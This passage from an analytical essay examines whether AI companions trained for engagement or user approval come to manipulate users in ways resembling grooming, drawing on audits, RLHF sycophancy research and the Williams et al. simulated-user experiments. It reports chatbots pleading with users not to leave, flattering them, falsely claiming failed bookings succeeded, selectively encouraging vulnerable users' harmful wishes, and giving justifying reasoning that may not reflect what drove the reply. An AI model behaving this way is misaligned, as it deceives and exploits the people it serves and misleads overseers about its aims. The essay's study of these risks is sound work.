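Flourish, the only app in the audit that sold no premium features, was also the only one that never tried to stop the user from leaving, which gives the inference some support. But it differs from the others in too many ways for the comparison to show much. For example, it focuses on wellness, while others let users choose among characters, some of whom are meant to be difficult. Training on what keeps people talking could also produce messages that discourage leaving, without anybody planning them. So the commercial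 interest is clear, and a deliberate plan to keep people there by making them feel bad is plausible.

### The case for companions

People who use AI companions often say the companions help them, and some experiments support this. De Freitas reports that talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. In another study, texting a randomly assigned person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. In a survey of Replika users, 3% said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Nobody can check those reports, but if even some are accurate, the benefit is very large.

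Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI more intensively had higher well-being on average, while those who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they used it a lot or told it a great deal about themselves. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use it for companionship. The survey measured everything at once, so it can't show whether using it for companionship made some people unhappier or unhappy people were looking for a companion.

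Interviewees said their companions had taught them to talk about feelings, stay calm when others lost their temper and expect better treatment from a partner. One man, whose human ex-girlfriend had disliked him talking to anyone else, learned from his companion that a partner could encourage him to have a life of his own.

Other reported benefits are harder to assess. The same man gave up his anxiety medication and therapy after following his companion's suggestions, and says his anxiety is much better. He may be right. But a member of a high-demand group might also say she no longer needed her doctor, and that alone would tell us little about whether she was well. A doctor who knew him could help settle the matter.

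### Have anyone's values changed?

A few accounts describe something like a change in values. One teenager wrote in a post that they were starting to resemble the characters they played more than they were comfortable with. A 22-year-old man who had created his companion on ChatGPT noticed that he now wanted a human partner to be "a little more obedient". He knew this wasn't realistic but couldn't help wishing for it.

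His case differs from the changes that high-demand groups produce, because he got used to being obeyed, while members of Heaven's Gate learned to obey. A companion that agreed with everything could make someone worse at living with other people without pressing them to accept anything. If this is a common effect, anyone looking only for threats and guilt would miss it. Another interviewee said that after so much one-sided validation, she found it harder to comfort a friend.

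The 20-year-old who couldn't stay away from her companion had never been in a relationship before, and says the companion taught her what love is. She now thinks she could accept a marriage arranged by her family, even one without love, provided it didn't harm her or her interests, because she has already had her ideal relationship. We don't know what she would have said about such a marriage before she had the companion, or whether she will say the same at 30. If the relationship did change her mind, nobody seems to have intended that.

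## Can an AI companion do this wrong if nobody intends it?

If a man had changed the 20-year-old's mind about marriage over a year of nightly conversations, her friends would ask what he wanted. Grooming usually has a hidden purpose, but a chatbot may generate pleas not to log off only because similar replies kept earlier users talking.

A man can commit the English offence of coercive control without intending the effect on his partner, but he does at least mean to tell her to stay at home. With an AI companion, it may be hard to find anyone who meant it to say such a thing.

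### How training can produce a clingy companion

Companies first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using feedback on its replies. The feedback may come from paid raters, from users who click a thumbs-up, or from a measurement such as how long people keep talking. Knox and colleagues cite the companion XiaoIce, which its developers explicitly optimised for engagement.

Suppose that 1 in 100 of a chatbot's replies to a goodbye asks the user to stay, because some people in its training text talk that way. Users keep chatting after 30% of these clingy replies and after 10% of ordinary ones. The company collects the replies after which people stayed and trains the next version to write replies in the same proportions. About 3% of the collected replies are clingy, so the next version writes clingy replies about 3% of the time. The odds of a clingy reply triple each time the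 company repeats this process, and after five rounds 71% of replies to a goodbye ask the user to stay. The numbers are invented, but in this example nobody at the company has to write a clingy reply or even read one.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a similar process mathematically for flattery. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to score well with the reward model. If raters favour replies that agree with them, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and adjusting the chatbot can then amplify that bias. The paper proves that flattery increases if flattering replies are already overrepresented among the chatbot's high-scoring replies, so the increase isn't inevitable. In the goodbye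 example, the share of clingy replies would have stayed at 1% if ordinary replies had kept people talking just as often.

Something like this has happened to a very widely used chatbot. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. The withdrawal suggests that OpenAI hadn't wanted the flattery. The same paper cites a finding by Sharma and others that raters tended to prefer replies that matched a user's beliefs.

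Flattering a user is very different from isolating her, though. Training would favour jealous remarks about her friends only if such remarks earned better feedback than friendly ones. That could easily happen if the company measures the length of each conversation, since a user who cancels her plans has more time to chat. It is less likely if the company measures whether she still subscribes a year later, because crude pleading puts people off. But in the goodbye experiments, hinting at "one more thing" to say put off hardly anyone, so measuring over a longer period might remove the crudest behaviour and leave the subtler kind.

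### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the chatbot on this feedback over several rounds, in settings that resembled therapy, travel booking, advice about risky choices and political discussion.

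Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement. In the booking setting, it learned to tell users that their booking had gone through when the tool had failed and they couldn't see the failure.

The result closest to grooming came from an experiment in which only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving the other 98% sensible advice, and the effect showed little sign of fading when the vulnerable group was even smaller. An abuser who looks for a lonely child makes a similar selection on purpose, but here the training process only had to link certain cues to a thumbs-up.

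Attempts to prevent this worked poorly. The researchers made standard safety examples up to 75% of the training data, which barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting but improved the chatbot's scores on general tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and began discouraging people from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

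The researchers also let the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. When the reply was harmful, the reasoning nearly always justified it as good for the user. The researchers warn that such reasoning may not show what produced the reply, so asking a companion about its aims is a poor way to discover them.

No real people took part, and the researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward harm. They note in defense that a small minority of such users is enough to produce the effect. The comparison with grooming is limited more by the length of the conversations, which was only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. So the experiment shows that approval can teach a chatbot to single out vulnerable people, but not that it can teach one to manipulate them gradually over months. Williams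 and colleagues expect that better training methods would make manipulation over longer conversations more effective.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined people's real conversations with chatbots, some of which ran to tens of thousands of messages. After a message expressing romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. They also went on longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or sentience. These messages may not have lengthened the conversations, because people who were already absorbed may have prompted them and would have kept talking anyway. But a company that trained a chatbot on whatever appears in long conversations would reinforce these messages either way.

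The user can also take the steps herself. *CoMPASS* (2026) is a test in which a simulated user grows more dependent on a chatbot in stages. Early on, she asks it what she should do rather than what her options are. Later she says it guides her better than the people in her life, and asks it to confirm that relying on it is reasonable. Eventually she finds it hard to decide anything without it. In comparison conversations, the simulated user avoids becoming more dependent. A companion that agreed with each of her remarks could help her become dependent without ever suggesting it.

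### Does manipulation need an intention?

Many philosophers think manipulation requires intention. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) discusses an example from Marcia Baron, in which someone apologises for manipulating a friend and adds that he didn't mean to or realise he was doing it. The apology sounds odd, apparently because manipulation is deliberate. We also blame manipulators, and blame makes sense only for someone who can form intentions. Without this requirement, it is hard to say why a week of rain doesn't manipulate a lonely person into staying at home. On this view, an AI companion is a tool, and only a person can manipulate anyone with it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) reports that a UK court took a similar line on inventions, calling an AI a "highly sophisticated tool" when it refused to recognise it as an inventor.

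People seem to manipulate each other without a conscious plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts are a way of making them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Requiring intent would also give companies a reason not to check their companions' replies, because a company that never read them would be less to blame than one that read them and released the product anyway.

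The philosopher Michael Klenk proposes a weaker requirement. He thinks a person manipulates others when he chooses a way of influencing them because it works, and not because it helps them see their reasons. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of software that tests several versions of a website and automatically adopts the most effective one. The winning version may contain a trick that the owner never noticed. She didn't intend to trick anyone, but she didn't care how the page influenced people as long as it was effective. Klenk's idea can also apply to a system with no mind if we ask what function its features have. One suggested test is to compare a system's reply with the one it would have given if its function had been to show the user her reasons. If a user who starts work at seven says goodbye at midnight, a system with that function would presumably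 reply "good night".

This criterion may condemn too much. The 2025 paper acknowledges that it might make all generative AI manipulative, since predicting text is not the same as revealing reasons. Jongepier and Klenk also describe Moti Gorin's example of a politician who wins votes with sound arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about the environment at all. Gorin thinks she manipulates the voters, though they have heard good reasons and may be right to vote for her. Similarly, a company might train a companion to give excellent advice only because that keeps customers. The company's indifference seems a reason to distrust it, but it is hard to say that the company wrongs its customers until good advice conflicts with profit.

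A third approach attributes the purpose to the company, because someone there chose what to measure. *Manipulation and the AI Act* distinguishes several degrees of responsibility. Replika's app store description offered users "an actual emotional connection", so its makers directly intended people to become attached. Jeremy Bentham's example of indirect intention is a hunter who shoots at a deer knowing that he is also likely to hit King William II. A company that trains for time spent, knowing that this will probably draw some users away from their friends, is in much the same position. If it didn't know but should have, it may still be negligent. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) makes a related proposal for chatbots that people use for mental health support, which is to ask whether companies recognise these tendencies as foreseeable and refuse to let engagement outweigh the risks, rather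 than whether they intended them.

Foreseeing harm is different from aiming at it, and every carmaker foresees crashes. But carmakers are expected to fit seat belts, and an AI company can change what it measures. A developer who trained for engagement in 2020 could more plausibly claim to be surprised by the harm than one who does so now, after the experiments of 2024, the GPT-4o update and the audits of companion apps. Responsibility can also be divided, as when a user of Character.AI writes a possessive character and the company's model plays it.

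Klenk's criterion is the most useful of these for identifying bad replies, and the company should correct them because it chose what to measure. If nobody planned the harm, though, the company's wrong is more like that of a badly run care home than that of a child abuser. Its users may be hurt just as much, but calling its conduct "grooming" would be misleading.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's ban on manipulative AI can apply even when a system distorts people's behaviour without being designed to. A provider that took suitable precautions may escape the ban if the effect was incidental. The ban also requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, so losing one evening to an AI companion would not count, although official guidelines allow for harm that accumulates. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers age,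 disability and social or economic situation, but not loneliness, so a lonely adult would usually have to rely on the ban on manipulation.

### A destination that nobody planned

Hiding where the steps lead is much of what is wrong with cult recruitment, but it is unclear what a companion hides if it has no plan. Elliott compares a groomer with a thermostat, which has no plan but does have a setting, and turns up the heat if someone opens a window. A river also ends up somewhere, but it doesn't respond to resistance. A companion trained to maximise the time users spend with it is more like the thermostat, because if guilt stops working on users, the next round of training will favour another tactic. It seems fair to call an outcome a destination if the system keeps moving people towards it when they resist.

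Two things may then be hidden from the user. One is the setting, such as time spent, which the company knows. The other is how that setting will affect someone like her, which perhaps nobody knows. Publishing the setting would help, but it wouldn't warn her that she might stop seeing her sister.

A reasonable rule is that a company conceals the destination if it could have found out where its measurement tends to lead people and told them, but didn't. If nobody could have known, the user was unlucky, and the company's duty to warn her begins once there is evidence.

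### Three companions for one lonely user

Suppose Maya has moved to a new city for work, where she knows nobody, and uses one of three AI companions for 16 weeks. All three are warm, and each would change her life by small steps.

The engagement companion comes from a company that trains it to increase the time users spend with it. Maya starts by chatting with it for 20 minutes an evening, and the chats get ten minutes longer each week until they last three hours. The companion never criticises anyone she meets, but she drops out of a Thursday quiz because her evenings are full.

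The secret coach presents itself as a friend, but its designers have instructed it to make users healthier without telling them. It ends its conversation with Maya ten minutes earlier each week, so her bedtime moves from 2 a.m. to 11:20 p.m. It also keeps asking about her sister until Maya phones her every Sunday.

The open coach first asks Maya what she wants, and she writes that she would like to see people twice a week. It suggests small steps towards this goal. She can see why it makes each suggestion, change the goal or switch the coaching off. After 16 weeks she is going out about once a week, which is less than she hoped.

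| Feature | Engagement companion | Secret coach | Open coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden end | The measurement, and perhaps where it leads | Yes, deliberately | No |
| Isolation | Crowds out other people | No, it reconnects her | No |
| Cost of leaving | Rises as other company disappears | Loss of a trusted "friend" | Low, since she keeps her plan |
| Works on a weakness | Yes, her loneliness | Yes, her loneliness | Yes, at her request |
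| Who gains | Mainly the company | Mainly Maya | Mainly Maya |
| Outcome | Three hours a night and no friends | Better sleep and weekly calls | One outing a week |

The engagement companion shares the most features with the abusive patterns, although nobody planned any of those features. They also reinforce each other, because once Maya has dropped the quiz, nobody sees her often enough to remark on her evenings. Only the secret coach has a hidden purpose like a groomer's. If that were all that mattered, it would be the worst of the three, which can't be right.

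Many people would excuse the secret coach's secrecy because Maya's results with it are the best of the three, but it isn't obvious what to compare those results with. Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if it leaves someone worse off than they would be with no companion or with a more responsibly designed one. By that standard, the engagement companion could relieve some of Maya's loneliness and still harm her. She is clearly better off with the secret coach than with no companion, but nobody has tested it against a version that asks permission.

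Suppose the secret coach makes ten changes to Maya's life. Nine suit her, but the tenth puts her off a late-night choir where she would have made friends. If the coach had told her about all ten, she might have accepted only five of the good ones and rejected the bad one. Secrecy then gives the better result unless losing the choir harms her more than the four extra good changes help her. So openness may sometimes produce worse results, and the case for it can't rest on results alone.

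But Maya can't correct the mistake about the choir, because she doesn't know that anyone made a decision about it. She also wouldn't notice if a new owner told the coach to promote a brand of sleeping pills. Sixteen good weeks are evidence that the coach's present designers mean well and mostly judge well, but we can't infer much from them about whether it is safe to let anyone have this power over her.

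Some influence is inevitable, since even a companion that never mentions sleep affects when Maya goes to bed. This doesn't excuse the secret coach's hidden plan, though a defender could argue that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar defence of nudges, which are small changes to how people see their options. It imagines a man on a packed train, where everyone bumps into everyone else. He uses this as cover to push a rival for a job out of the closing doors. He is still to blame for the push, although some bumping was inevitable.

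The defender's better argument is that telling people would spoil the effect. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, offer some support. They had 22 adults chat for a month with a companion called Day, which had conversational goals they didn't know about. When the researchers revealed these goals, some participants felt empowered, but others were disenchanted and felt manipulated. This reaction suggests that openness has a downside, but also that some people mind being steered in secret, even by a harmless research project.

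The secret coach could get most of its benefits by asking once, at the start, whether it may encourage better habits without pointing it out each time. Anyone who says yes has agreed and can withdraw. Secrecy then makes a difference only for people who would have said no, and they have the strongest claim to be left alone. A depressed person may refuse many things that would help, and a good friend wouldn't accept her first refusal. But she can see what a friend is doing and tell him to stop, which she can't do with a secret coach.

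The open coach could still propose a slightly easier goal each week, and Maya might approve every revision until the goal was to chat with the coach twice a week. A saved copy of the goal she first wrote would protect her, much like a sister who remembers what she used to think. If the company trained the coach on users' approval, inspecting her goal would not show Maya what was shaping its replies. She would also need to know what the company measured.

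### How a companion differs from a human groomer

A groomer can usually work on only a few people at a time, but one change to a companion can affect all its users at once, so even a rare problem can involve many people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 1,500 in every million, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Many of them may be fine, and the report describes the evidence on mental health effects as limited.

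A companion, unlike a human groomer, is also available at any hour, and this is a great help to someone with nobody to call. *Engagement-Optimized Care* describes people using chatbots when formal care was unavailable, but warns that a constant listener can gradually displace therapy and friends. Human conversations end when someone gets tired, and Shen and colleagues note that chatbots lack such natural stopping points. They add that a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations can make users feel understood and so keep them talking. Similarly, Jongepier and Klenk observe that people's advice and warnings affect us more the better they know us. A companion's memory makes its good advice more persuasive too.

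The most hopeful difference is that companions leave records. Researchers who study grooming mostly rely on what survivors remember and what offenders admit. A companion's logs can show whether a user started seeing less of her friends before or after she grew dependent on it, to the extent she wrote about it. A company could also run an experiment that nobody ran on the Unification Church's workshops, by giving some users, chosen at random, a version trained on a different measurement and comparing how the two groups fared.

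Companies may be as reluctant as the church to allow random checks, and they hold the conversation logs. Random checks can also miss harm that falls on a few people. Suppose a companion treats 2% of its users badly in every conversation and everyone else well. An auditor who reads one conversation from each of 100 random users has a 13% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.98¹⁰⁰). If the companion mistreats only 0.15% of users, that chance rises to 86%. Auditors would do better to start with the most dependent users, but those users' conversations are likely to be the most private.
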